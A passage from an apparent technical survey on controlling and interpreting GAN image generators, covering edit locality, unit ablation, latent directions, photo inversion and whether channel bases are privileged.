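| StyleSpace channel | 2.31 | 2.43 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| LowRankGAN | 5.61 | 4.96 | 8.44 | 5.52 |
| ReSeFa | 2.51 | 2.11 | 1.53 | 1.64 |

In the ReSeFa paper, which proposes a competing method, the style channels had the smallest error for three of the four edits. ReSeFa preserved identity better in all four, scoring between 0.83 and 0.89 on a similarity scale where higher is better. The style channels scored 0.51 both for closing the eyes and for closing the mouth. In the sample pictures, closing the eyes with a channel could make an eyebrow disappear, and closing the mouth shrank the jaw. Such changes involve few pixels but are easy to notice on a face, which may explain the lower identity scores.

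The errors also depend on how strongly each method edits the image. The eye channel changed the eyes relatively little, which may partly explain its low error outside them.

### Comparing change outside with change inside

A ratio makes it harder for a weak edit to look local. Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues (2022), in *PandA*, use the region-of-interest ratio (ROIR):

ROIR = average of ‖(1 − M) ∗ (x − x′)‖ / ‖M ∗ (x − x′)‖

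Here x is the original image, x′ is the edited one, and the mask M is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. The bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose two pixels inside the region change by 6 and 8, and 100 pixels outside change by 0.5 each. The change inside is √(36 + 64) = 10, the change outside is √(100 × 0.25) = 5, and the ROIR is 5/10 = 0.5. With 400 such pixels outside, the ROIR would be 1.

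Small changes over a large background therefore add up. If the eyes cover 2% of an image, an ROIR of 1 means that a typical pixel outside them changes only a seventh as much as one inside. Oldfield and colleagues measured the ratio on 10,000 faces per edit, where lower is better:

| Method | Eyes | Nose | Open mouth | Smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeFa | 5.01 | 6.89 | 3.45 | 5.04 |
| GANSpace | 2.80 | 4.89 | 3.25 | 2.44 |
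| LowRankGAN | 1.78 | 5.07 | 1.82 | 2.31 |
| ReSeFa | 2.21 | 2.92 | 1.69 | 1.87 |
| StyleSpace | 1.26 | 1.70 | 1.24 | 2.06 |
| PandA | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

ReSeFa leaks less than SeFa and GANSpace on every edit, so designing a direction for one region helps. But StyleSpace leaks less than both region-specific methods on three edits, and only ReSeFa leaks less than StyleSpace on smiling. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' results and is good evidence that well-chosen style channels are more local than the latent directions tested so far. We can't infer much from it about typical channels, most of which fail Wu and colleagues' test.

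### Choosing the place and the appearance separately

PandA has the lowest ratio for all four edits. In six other edits, including eyebrow colour and gaze, it scored between 0.41 and 0.80, while StyleSpace scored between 1.50 and 2.52.

Its advantage comes from editing feature maps directly. PandA approximates the maps of image i as

Zᵢ ≈ AΛᵢPᵀ

Each column of P is a map of one part, such as the eyes. Each column of A is an appearance, a list of values for all the channels in the layer, and Λᵢ records how much of each appearance each part contains. The method learns A and P without labels and requires the entries of P to be zero or positive. Without this constraint, the learned parts spread over the whole image.

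To edit a part, PandA adds αapᵀ to the feature maps, where a is an appearance, p is the map of the part, and α sets the strength of the edit. With two channels, three locations and α = 1, a = (2, −1) and p = (0, 1, 0) add 2 to the first channel and −1 to the second, at the middle location only. A user can also redraw p. Oldfield and colleagues redrew it to cover just one eye and enlarged that eye without changing the other. This is difficult with LowRankGAN and ReSeFa because they treat the eyes as a pair.

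An appearance generally involves many channels, so PandA's edits are local but not sparse. The map p keeps them in place. The low ratios are therefore better evidence for editing at chosen locations, as Bau and colleagues do, than for using single channels.

Oldfield and colleagues report that edits to feature maps are more likely to produce visible flaws than edits to latent codes. Collins and colleagues saw a similar problem when they pasted one face's feature maps into another's. The change stayed inside the edited region, but a nose could end up pointing in a different direction from the face.

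### Giving each region its own code

Kafri, Patashnik and colleagues (2021), in *StyleFusion*, keep the edit in the styles but give every region a separate code. A network combines two codes channel by channel:

s′ = q ⊙ s_A + (1 − q) ⊙ s_B

Each entry of q lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much of that channel comes from s_A. If s_A controls the face and s_B the hair, q should be near 1 for channels that mainly affect the face. During training, the method shifts one region's code slightly towards a random code and penalises any change in the other region's pixels. Repeating this for smaller and smaller regions gives separate codes for parts such as the eyes and mouth.

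A user can make an existing latent direction more local by applying it to a copy of the image's code and sending the edited copy only to the regions that should change. In Kafri and colleagues' examples, an ordinary smile edit also changed the shape of the face, while the restricted edit preserved it better.

Kafri and colleagues measured leakage by changing one region's code in 500 random images and averaging the pixel differences. The heat maps show most of the change in the intended region and very little elsewhere, but the researchers give no number to compare with the ROIR scores. They also acknowledge that changing the hairstyle can still affect a person's identity.

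### Attributes that have no single region

StyleFusion needs an extra code for pose and layout because these determine where all the regions are. ReSeFa could not find a direction for face pose in StyleGAN2, even with a large region. However, it rotated birds in BigGAN with little change to the grass or branches behind them. A pose edit can therefore stay within an object if the region covers the whole object.

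Age shows in the skin, the hair and the shape of the face, so a control that changed only one region would leave the rest of the person looking the wrong age. A low ROIR would be a defect for attributes like this.

Even an edit with an obvious location may need to change the area around it. Zhu, Feng and colleagues write that opening a mouth without moving the chin is nearly impossible, and that the eyes can be enlarged only so far if the eyebrows don't move. They therefore let the user relax the projection to allow some change outside the region. A smile may also raise the cheeks, so some of the "leakage" in the smile column could be part of a natural smile. PandA can change too little, for example by removing a tree but leaving its shadow on the ground.

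## Which control causes the change it is named for?

A control called "remove trees" or "add lipstick" should make that change at useful strengths in most images, both real and generated. The direct test is to apply the control to many images and measure how much of the named thing appears or disappears. Researchers have tested units most thoroughly in this way.

### Switching units off

In a Progressive GAN trained on conference rooms, Bau and colleagues found five groups of 20 units, in a layer of 512, that each had a large average causal effect on one kind of object. They set each group to zero in 1,000 generated images and measured what share of the object's pixels disappeared. Most of the people, curtains and windows vanished. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared.

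Windows were harder to remove from other scenes. In bedrooms they were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms. In some scenes they only shrank or turned into similar-looking objects such as paintings. A painting in place of a window counts as a successful removal if the segmentation network no longer labels it a window, so the pixel counts can make a control look more reliable than it is.

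Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has never learned to leave it out. Nearly every conference room has chairs, and nearly every bedroom has a window. It is also possible that more than 20 units help to draw chairs, so the units left on can still produce small ones. Switching off more chair units would help to distinguish the two explanations if the rest of the room stayed intact.

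Trees in church scenes fall in between, since removing 20 units eliminated about half of the tree pixels. In their later paper, Bau and colleagues report that the generator drew in their place the parts of the building that the trees had hidden. This is good evidence that the units control the trees, and that removing the units does more than blur whatever is at that location.

### Adding doors

To test the opposite change, insertion, Bau and colleagues set 20 door units in the fourth layer of a church generator to their average value for doors, one location at a time. On buildings, this often produced a door whose size, material and orientation matched the wall around it. It worked best in plausible places, such as where there was already a window or brickwork. If a door was already there, the edit could make it larger. The same edit produced no door in the sky or on a tree.

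To find out where the doors were lost, Bau and colleagues measured how much the edit changed each later layer, relative to its channels' usual activity. The change grew from layer to layer and peaked at the twelfth. The edit had a larger effect on the final feature maps near buildings than near trees or sky. The later layers therefore respond differently to the same 20 values depending on what surrounds them, but the researchers could not say how the network suppresses the door.

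A control's average effect can be misleading when the effect depends on location. If a control always adds a door at 10% of locations and never at the others, its average effect is the same as that of a control that adds a door 10% of the time at every location. The first control is much more useful, because a user can learn where it works. An average causal effect for doors should therefore be broken down by background, as Bau and colleagues do.

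### Repairing flawed images

Some units are most active in pictures with visible flaws. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images that activated each unit most and picked out 20 units whose images were distorted, which took about ten minutes. They then generated 10,000 images with high activations on these units and compared them with 50,000 real ones using FID, where a lower score means a closer match:

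| Images | FID | Share of ratings that preferred the edited image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.16 | – |
| 20 flaw-related units set to zero | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units set to zero | 43.17 | 49.9% |

Switching off 20 random units had no effect on FID and left raters evenly split, which shows that the improvement came from the choice of units. But the test covers images selected because the chosen units were active, so it does not show that the generator's average output improves this much.

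An automatic version scores each unit by the FID of the 10,000 images that activate it most. Half of the 20 units with the worst scores were also on the hand-picked list.

Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, tested the automatic version on three Progressive GANs. For a more targeted selection, they also labelled 2,000 generated images as normal or flawed and trained a classifier on these and some real images. They then used a heat map of the regions that led the classifier to label an image as flawed as a mask, and ranked units by how well their activity overlapped with it.

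Their third method, sequential correction, edits the first six layers instead of one and reduces the activity of the selected units without setting it to zero:

h′ = 0.9 × (1 − d) × h

Here h is the unit's activation and d is its overlap score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A unit with a score of 0.5 keeps 45% of its activation. The FID scores below come from 1,000 flawed images per generator:

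| Images | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed originals | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units removed | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units chosen by FID | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units chosen by overlap with flaws | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Sequential correction | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal generated images | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

Choosing which units to remove by their FID helped with churches and bedrooms but made faces worse, even compared with removing random units. One problem is that a unit can have a bad FID without causing flaws. Tousi and colleagues show a church unit that has the fifth-highest FID of 512, yet the images that activate it most look natural.

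Sequential correction did best in all three cases. It closed 94% of the gap between flawed and normal images for churches, 64% for bedrooms and 23% for faces. People who relabelled 500 corrected images per generator judged 47% to 55% of them to be normal and saw some improvement in at least 86%. The method changes the number of layers and the strength of the edit together, so we can't tell from these results how much the gentler scaling contributed.

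Tousi and colleagues also found side effects. Some corrected faces lost their glasses, one turned to a different angle, and one church changed its structure. Several units can cause the same flaw, so removing too few leaves it in place. In one church picture, both automatic top-20 lists missed some of the units that caused a texture error, while switching off 15 hand-picked units removed it. In another picture, removing more units gradually erased a stain but also degraded the trees and the church.

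### Whether zero is a normal value

If setting units to zero puts the network in a state it never reaches on its own, the picture may change because the network is malfunctioning. The change would then reveal little about what the units normally do.

Setting a unit to zero can create an abnormal combination of activations even when zero is a normal value for that unit. Suppose two units always have the same activation, so that (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) occur but (0, 2) never does. If both are at 2, setting only the first to zero gives the later layers (0, 2), which they never normally receive. Setting both to zero avoids this, as long as the remaining units' activations can occur together with (0, 0).

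*Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2018) defines an intervention as faithful if the original generator could make each resulting image from some latent code. It calls a group of channels modular if any values the group normally takes can occur with any values the other channels normally take. Changing such a group within its normal range is always faithful.

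To stay within that range, they copy the group's values from a second generated image instead of using a constant. They find groups by measuring which parts of the picture each channel affects and clustering channels that affect similar parts. In a face generator, one group transferred the hair from the second image to the first, and two others transferred different facial features. The edits reduced image quality only mildly, as measured by FID.

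For inserting doors, copied values may have an advantage over Bau and colleagues' constant, which is an average over all kinds of doors. The average of a glass door and a wooden one may be a pattern that no real door produces. A constant is easier to interpret, though, because the edit is identical in every image.

The evidence is mixed on whether setting units to zero does damage in itself. In Bau and colleagues' repair test, removing 20 random units did no measurable harm, while in Tousi and colleagues' test, removing random units raised FID by about 6 points in all three generators. The number of units may explain the difference. Tousi and colleagues generally edited 20% of a layer, or about 100 of 512 units, and found that FID rose steeply as they removed more. Zeroing 20 units therefore seems fairly safe, and the intact buildings behind the erased trees support this. When researchers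 ablate a hundred units, they need to compare the effect with that of ablating random units before attributing it to the units' normal role.

An unfaithful edit can still be useful. Besserve and colleagues point out that such edits may produce flaws, but also things outside the training data. Using BigGAN, they mixed a koala with a teddy bear and got a bear with a teddy's texture and a koala's colour.

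### How far a direction can go

Re-scoring, which compares classifier scores before and after an edit, provides causal evidence for directions. Shen and colleagues changed the codes directly, and the score rose for every attribute they targeted. But the results are averages, so a rise of 0.5 could mean that every face moved halfway, or that half of the faces changed completely and the rest not at all.

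Success rates for individual images are rarer. The best is about 90%, for LowRankGAN's directions for closing the eyes and mouth. The attribute-dependency test doesn't give a success rate for style channels because it excluded images on which any method failed.

The result also depends on how far the latent code moves along a direction. In the Progressive GAN, short steps along InterFaceGAN's gender direction changed the apparent gender and kept the person recognisable, but longer steps made the face look like a different person. Shen and colleagues call this the distance effect.

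The geometry of the latent space helps explain why long steps lose the original face. A typical code is about 22.6 units long. If the code starts near the boundary, a step of 3 along n contributes about 2% of the new code's squared length, so the new code keeps nearly everything that defined the original face. A step of 22.6 contributes half. Shen and colleagues represent an infinitely long step by using n itself as the code, which leaves nothing of the original, so every starting face ends up as the same picture.

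In StyleGAN, short steps in Z and W had similar effects, but long steps in W kept other features more stable. For example, turning a head a long way changed the person's skin colour more in Z than in W.

GANSpace's controls also have limits, which differ between components. Härkönen and colleagues measure each slider's movement in standard deviations of its component. Roughly the first ten components, including one that rotates the head, work up to about 2 standard deviations in either direction before the image becomes unrealistic. A later component, which makes the face rounder, works up to about 20. Latent codes vary less along the later components, so 20 standard deviations along one of them need not be ten times as far in W as 2 along an early one.

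Wu and colleagues warn that overly strong edits to style channels, too, make images unrealistic and cause classifiers to give unexpected results. A rising classifier score at high edit strength is therefore weak evidence that the control is still working.

### Faces that resist an edit

Some edits fail at any reasonable strength because of the starting image. Härkönen and colleagues call these "disallowed combinations". Their wrinkle control made adults look older but had no significant effect on a child. The makeup and lipstick controls worked on faces that looked female and did little or nothing to faces that looked male. The effects of the baldness and white-hair controls also depended on the starting face.

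Combining two controls can fail even when each works separately. One component roughly controls how masculine a face looks, and another controls age. Together they produced every combination except a masculine-looking little boy.

Other controls were much more dependable. Head rotation worked on every head that Härkönen and colleagues tried, and one BigGAN component zoomed in on the subject in every class they tested. A later component made pictures bluer, which looked like winter in some classes and night in others, so "bluer" would be a reliable name for it, unlike "winter".

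Disallowed combinations resemble the doors that failed to appear in the sky, but the cause is less certain: the generator may be unable to draw lipstick on a man, or this direction may not produce it. The wrinkle and makeup edits each used one component in a single layer, so other edits might succeed. A search for codes of men with lipstick, like Chen and colleagues' search for old faces without eyeglasses, would show whether the generator or the control is responsible. A lipstick control that works only on women is also a more serious limitation, because users are more likely to want lipstick on a man than a door in the sky.

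### When correlation picks the wrong control

Most methods for finding a control begin with a correlation. Moraffah, Karami and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, note that methods based only on correlations cannot estimate how altering a component would change a model's output.

Suppose a latent space has two normally distributed coordinates, w₁ and w₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Hair grayness depends only on w₁, while w₂ controls wrinkles.

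The difference between the average codes of people with and without gray hair gives a direction. If the groups differ by 1 in w₁, they also differ by 0.8 in w₂, because the two coordinates tend to rise together. The direction is therefore (1, 0.8), and moving along it adds wrinkles as well as gray hair.

Linear regression uses both coordinates at once to predict grayness. Its coefficients are Σ⁻¹c, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the coordinates and c lists each coordinate's covariance with grayness:

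Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]] and c = (1, 0.8), so Σ⁻¹c = (1, 0)

w₂ does not improve the prediction once w₁ is known, so its coefficient is 0. Moving along (1, 0) changes the hair but not the wrinkles.

Wu and colleagues' relevance score θ is computed one channel at a time, so it has the same weakness as the difference of averages. If w₁ and w₂ are style channels and the example images have an average w₁ of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, then their average w₂ is 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.68. θ is therefore 5 for the first channel and about 2.4 for the second. The channels are ranked correctly, but the second still looks like a promising control for gray hair even though it has no effect on it.

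The ranking of channels can also be wrong. In the toy generator with styles 2w₁, w₂ and w₁ + w₂, the third style could predict smiling perfectly without helping to draw the smile. If w₁ and w₂ are independent, and the example faces lie on average 2 standard deviations above the mean of w₁ + w₂ with a spread of 0.4, the third style has a θ of 5 and the others have about 1.9, so the highest-ranked channel would have no effect on the smile.

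Regression can't solve this problem in S. In ordinary images, the third style always equals half the first plus the second, so the coefficients (0, 0, 1) and (½, 1, 0) predict smiling equally well, however many images the researcher collects. The same problem arises in the real generator, where 512 numbers determine all 9,088 styles. Finding the channels that produce the smile requires changing them separately, as Wu and colleagues did by hand and AttFind does automatically. A user who relied on the θ ranking alone would have picked a verified control for only 14 of the 26 attributes.

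### SVM normals and isotropic codes

InterFaceGAN's SVM uses all the coordinates together, as regression does, but does not always find the same direction. With enough clear examples and little penalty on large weights, it can recover a boundary close to w₁ = 0, whose normal is (1, 0). With a very strong penalty, every example has equal influence, so for two groups of equal size the normal points along the difference of their averages, (1, 0.8). Real fits can fall anywhere between these two directions.

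The methods agree when the code is isotropic, meaning that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Σ is then a multiple of the identity matrix, so Σ⁻¹c points the same way as c. If w₁ and w₂ were uncorrelated, gray-haired people would have an average w₂ of 0. The difference of averages would be (1, 0), θ would be close to 0 for the second channel, and the SVM's direction should not tilt towards that channel.

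The Z spaces of StyleGAN and the Progressive GAN are isotropic. This removes one source of error, but attributes can still overlap, as age and gender do in the Progressive GAN. W is far from isotropic. Härkönen and colleagues found that its first 100 principal components held 85% of the variance in a portrait model, compared with the roughly 20% they would hold if W were isotropic.

The difference of averages in W can be corrected by dividing its coordinate along each principal component by that component's variance. In the example, the components are the sum and the difference of w₁ and w₂, scaled to length 1, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. The direction (1, 0.8) has coordinates 1.8/√2 and 0.2/√2 along them. Dividing by the variances gives 1/√2 for both, which is the direction (1, 0). In W, many components have small variances, so dividing by them could greatly amplify sampling errors. The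 correction also doesn't fix biased labels. If the gray-hair classifier responds to wrinkles, regression will reproduce that mistake.

### Editing real photographs

To edit a photograph, the user must first find a code that makes the generator reproduce it, a step called inversion. Shen and colleagues compared two ways to do this. Optimising a separate code for each StyleGAN layer took about three minutes per image and preserved identity and facial details better. An encoder, a network trained to predict the code, took less than a tenth of a second. InterFaceGAN's directions for attributes such as age and pose worked with both, though the two methods used different generators.

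Wu and colleagues reconstructed photographs by optimising codes in W, W+ and S. S gave the most accurate reconstructions, followed by W+ and then W, but the order was reversed for how natural later edits looked. Codes from S developed obvious flaws when edited. The evidence consists of sample pictures.

The toy generator shows why the two goals conflict. Suppose the styles (2, 1, 5) best match a photograph, but no code in W can produce them. An optimiser working in S can use these styles exactly, but the generator received no such combination in training, so its response to further changes is unpredictable. An optimiser working in W can only use combinations that W produces, such as (2.7, 2.3, 3.7). The resulting image resembles the photograph less, but the generator was trained on combinations of this kind.

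Editing a single channel also moves the style code outside the set that W can produce, but such edits often work well, so being outside that set is not harmful in itself. A code found by inverting an image into S may already be far outside the set, along thousands of channels, before any edit.

To fix this, Wu and colleagues combined the two approaches. They trained an encoder to predict styles in S from real portraits, which they reduced to 128×128 pixels to save computation. Its reconstructions resembled the photographs but looked slightly compressed. They then optimised the encoder's output for 50 steps, instead of the usual few thousand. This removed the flaws, and the resulting codes allowed natural-looking edits. Wu and colleagues believe that the encoder places photographs closer to the images the generator normally makes, and that 50 steps are too few to move them far from there.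 The examples include portraits from a collection that neither the encoder nor the generator was trained on.

To avoid inversion, Shen and colleagues generated 10,000 pairs of faces before and after an InterFaceGAN edit and trained a separate network to turn the first face in each pair into the second. The network edited photographs quickly and preserved identity better than the encoder. It worked for eyeglasses and gender but less well for smiling, which requires the lips to move, and it could not learn to turn heads.

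Editing units raises the same reconstruction problem. Bau, Strobelt and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior*, found that a Progressive GAN could reproduce only the rough shapes and colours of a photograph, so they adapted the generator to each picture. The early layers, where the edits to objects take place, stay fixed. In the later layers, a small network learns corrections δ that multiply the feature maps by 1 + δ, so that the result matches the photograph outside the area the user has painted. A penalty keeps the corrections small. Changing the later layers' weights directly also matched the photograph, but small changes in the code then produced flaws.

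The adaptation takes 1,000 steps and less than 30 seconds. Stopping after 100 steps leaves about four times as much squared error in the unedited area. In tests of human perception, the method did better than techniques that paste new content into the photograph. Keeping the early layers unchanged lets the door and tree units keep the roles they had in generated scenes, but edits to a photograph can then have the same limits as edits to those scenes, such as failing to add a door to the sky.

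## Is the channel basis privileged?

A control for gray hair could point in any direction inside a layer, and each channel is one of the layer's axes. Searching the channels for controls makes sense only if those axes make better controls than other directions. Randomly rotating the axes of a 512-channel layer turns each one into a mixture of all 512 channels. The new axes describe the feature maps as completely as the old ones. If they also made equally good controls, the channels would be an arbitrary place to search.

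*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a network's basis privileged when the architecture encourages features to line up with the axes. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model, have no privileged basis, because multiplying every embedding by a random invertible matrix M and the weights that follow by M⁻¹ changes what every coordinate means but leaves the model's outputs the same. An activation function that acts on each coordinate separately breaks this symmetry and makes the basis privileged. The paper warns that features often don't line up with the axes even then, and that a privileged basis is only the minimum condition for asking what a single unit means.

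### Rotations the generator can absorb

The same test works at every stage of a generator. We rotate the numbers at that stage with an orthogonal matrix Q, which preserves lengths and angles, and check whether we can adjust the weights on either side to keep the generator's output the same.

The latent space Z usually has no privileged basis. The numbers in a code z are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so for any rotation Q, Qz has the same distribution as z. If the generator's first layer multiplies z by a matrix B, replacing B with BQᵀ gives the same images from the rotated codes, because BQᵀQz = Bz. This applies to Progressive GAN and to the input of StyleGAN's mapping network.

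BigGAN is different because each 20-number chunk of its z goes to a different layer. The weights applied to a chunk can undo any rotation within it. But if a rotation mixes two chunks, the layers that receive them lose some of their original input, and no choice of weights can recover it. In the 128-pixel BigGAN, the six groups of 20 dimensions are therefore privileged, but no single axis within a group is.

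For W, the answer depends on how the mapping network ends. Wulff and Torralba (2020), in *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space*, report that its last step is a leaky ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and multiplies negative ones by a small factor, 0.2 in StyleGAN2. *Improved StyleGAN Embedding* (2020) gives the same factor. The layers after W could absorb a rotation because they begin with affine maps, but the mapping network's last layer can't, because rotating before the leaky ReLU gives a different result from rotating after it. For example, if the last layer's weights produce (1, −1), the leaky ReLU turns this into (1, −0.2), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (0.85, 0.57). Rotating (1, −1) first and then applying the leaky ReLU gives (1.41, 0).

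Wulff and Torralba found that single coordinates of w have very irregular distributions, but that these looked close to Gaussian after they multiplied the negative values by 5 to undo the leaky ReLU. W's coordinates are therefore privileged in Elhage and colleagues' sense, but hardly anyone edits with them, and they had lower DCI scores than style channels. W has a second set of special axes, the principal components that GANSpace uses. These come from the distribution of the codes and need not coincide with the coordinates.

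The styles break the symmetry more strongly. Let h be the list of values that a layer's channels have at one location. The styles turn h into diag(s)h, where diag(s) has the styles on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In rotated coordinates the same operation is Q diag(s) Qᵀ. For two channels with s = (2, 1) and a rotation of 45 degrees,

Q = (1/√2) [[1, −1], [1, 1]], so Q diag(s) Qᵀ = [[1.5, 0.5], [0.5, 1.5]]

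Each rotated channel now has to be rescaled and have half of the other one added to it. A style can only multiply its own channel by a number, so StyleGAN2 can't do this. The off-diagonal 0.5 is half the difference between the two styles and disappears only when they are equal. The next convolution can't fix this either, because its underlying weights are the same for every image while the styles change.

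The argument holds for any number of channels. If Q diag(s) Qᵀ equals a diagonal matrix diag(d), then Q diag(s) = diag(d) Q, which means that every entry of Q satisfies

q_ij (s_j − d_i) = 0

When all the styles differ, at most one s_j can equal a given d_i, so each row of Q has a single nonzero entry, which must be 1 or −1. Such a matrix can only reorder the channels or flip their signs. The leaky ReLU in each convolutional layer rules out the sign flips because it scales positive and negative values differently.

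| Stage | What treats coordinates separately | Rotations the generator can absorb |
|---|---|---|
| Z in the Progressive GAN and StyleGAN | Nothing | All |
| Z in BigGAN | The split into chunks | Those within a chunk |
| W | Leaky ReLU at the end of the mapping network | Only renumbering |
| Feature maps of the Progressive GAN | Leaky ReLU | Only renumbering |
| Feature maps of StyleGAN2, and so S | Styles, demodulation, leaky ReLU | Only renumbering |

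The last row includes the 3,040 style channels of the colour-output layers. Each of these also scales one feature map, but Wu and colleagues found none that gives localized control. The symmetry argument applies equally to these channels and the smile channel, so it can't explain why only some channels are useful.

An operation can also help units match objects without favouring any axis. A normalisation step gave Bau and colleagues' Progressive GAN more matching units. This step only divides the channel values at each location by their overall size, and rotating the axes doesn't change that size.

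### Coordinates, random directions and learned directions

Voynov and Babenko compared a latent space's own axes with random ones. The table gives the share of directions that their raters accepted as consistent and easy to understand:

| Generator | Random | Coordinate axes | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Anime faces | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Progressive GAN, celebrity faces | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
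| BigGAN, 1,000 classes of object | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

In the first three generators, coordinate axes did no better than random directions, as expected from the symmetry argument for a code that enters only at the first layer. In BigGAN, the axes did more than three times as well as random directions and nearly matched the directions found by training.

The split code is probably the reason. A step along one coordinate of BigGAN's z changes the input of a single layer. A random direction has, on average, a sixth of its squared length in each of the six chunks, so it changes the inputs of all six layers together. The kinds of change that raters recognised fit this explanation. Among the accepted random directions, 84% changed geometry, all of them by zooming, and none changed texture. Among the accepted coordinates, 17% changed geometry, 45% colour and 38% texture. The chunk that feeds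 the first, coarsest layer also contains 17% of the coordinates (one in six), though the match with the geometry figure may be a coincidence.

Rotating the axes within each chunk would test the explanation. The rotated axes should still score about 0.66 if the split accounts for the whole advantage, but the score should fall towards 0.19 if single coordinates matter. Voynov and Babenko used only random directions across the full code, so their result can't distinguish between these possibilities. It also isn't direct evidence about channels, since a coordinate of z is an input number and not a feature map.

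Another of their measurements is harder to reconcile with the symmetry argument. In the Progressive GAN, their reconstructor, the network that predicts which direction produced a change, was right 82% of the time for coordinate axes and 60% for random directions. If all rotations of Z were equivalent, these figures should be about the same. The gap may come from differences between training runs or from the way the generator learned. Adam, an optimiser that many GANs use, adapts its step size for each weight separately, so training can treat the axes differently even when the architecture treats them the same.

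### Rotation tests in image classifiers

Testing whether concepts lie along privileged axes requires rotating the axes and counting how many concepts are lost. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did this in *Network Dissection* for AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they had trained to recognise types of places. They counted the distinct visual concepts that at least one of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer matched with an IoU above 0.04. When they applied a random rotation to the units, the count fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

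A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets and found a drop in both. It also retrained the top layers of a place classifier on rotated features. Accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when the same layers were retrained without rotation. The classifier could use either set of axes about equally well, although people could name far more of the original ones.

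Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) got a different result in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* by rotating a layer's values before the activation function. They did this in a small image classifier with 92% accuracy, then froze the rotated layer and retrained the layers after it. Accuracy fell substantially, and rotating every layer in turn lowered it about as much as leaving those layers untrained. Both results fit the symmetry argument, because the next layer's weights can undo a rotation applied after an activation function but not one applied before it. StyleGAN's mapping network can't produce a rotated w for the same reason.

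Privileged axes could still differ from network to network. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers from different random starting weights and matched their units as well as possible. The correlation between matched units stayed nearly constant as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. For all but the narrowest networks, it was lower than the correlation between matched units in two untrained networks. So a network needs a certain kind of basis, but many different bases meet that requirement.

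Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a different comparison. Their method lets a unit divide its match among several partners, so it can compare networks with different numbers of units. As they rotated one network's axes further, the correlation fell steadily, both for networks that differed only in their starting weights and for networks with different architectures or training sets. The two studies use different standards, and units can match across networks better than rotated axes do while still being far from a one-to-one match.

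In GAN editing, a channel number is useful only in the generator where someone found it. Channel 286 of layer 11 controls gray hair in one trained StyleGAN2. A second training run might well produce a gray-hair channel too, but there is no reason to expect it to have the same number, and the evidence from classifiers doesn't guarantee it would be as clean.

### What causes the alignment

All of these tests compare networks after training, so they can't show which part of the design makes units line up with concepts. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, changed the suspected cause, the activation function. In small autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and rebuild it, Bird replaced the usual function with ones that act along different directions, such as 48 directions in a layer of 24 neurons. To see where the activations gather, the method rotates a narrow cone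 through the plane containing two of these directions and records the share of activations inside it.

After training, the activations clustered around the directions that the new function favoured, not around the neurons' axes. The untrained networks showed no such clustering. Bird left out the activation function just before the layer under study, so the function could not have pushed the values there directly. This is good causal evidence that activation functions make a network's representations cluster around particular axes. But the clusters formed around only some of the favoured directions, and a cluster need not correspond to a concept that a person would recognise.

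*Contravariance Theory* (2026) instead attributes privileged axes to the constraints of the task. The two explanations are compatible, since the activation function could determine which axes are privileged while the task determines what they represent.

Beating a random rotation is also a weak test, because an axis can be better than a random mixture and still be far from the best available. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, therefore added an upper limit. They matched single units across language models, then repeated the comparison after a random rotation and after a rotation optimised for the best match. In nearly every comparison, the original axes matched better than the randomly rotated ones but worse than the optimised ones, so the researchers call them "partially canonical".

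Randomly rotating the axes lowered the correlation between matched units in all 12 pairs of models, but only from 0.27 to 0.25 on average. Elhage and colleagues give the main data path of a language model as an example of a space without a privileged basis. However, de Varda and colleagues mention the Adam optimizer as one possible reason why its axes might be special. If Adam does have this effect, it could also make the axes of Z special in a Progressive GAN.

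### More features than channels

Some findings that seem to count against channels are compatible with a privileged channel basis. A living-room generator had 65 units that matched sofas, but each could match sofas better than a random mixture of units would. The lack of a single channel for "young" is also compatible with a privileged basis, because age combines several features that have their own channels.

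Superposition is a more serious objection. Elhage and colleagues use the term for a layer that represents more features than it has dimensions. They trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, it represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

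In the pentagon, neighbouring features are 72 degrees apart, so activating one also activates each neighbour at cos 72° ≈ 0.31 of its strength. The other two features are 144 degrees away and receive −0.81, which a ReLU sets to zero. The interference is tolerable because rare features seldom occur together. But with five features and two axes, every axis responds to more than one feature. Even if one feature lies exactly along an axis, that axis also responds to two others at 0.31. Someone searching for single-channel controls would find that axis entangled, even though the basis is privileged.

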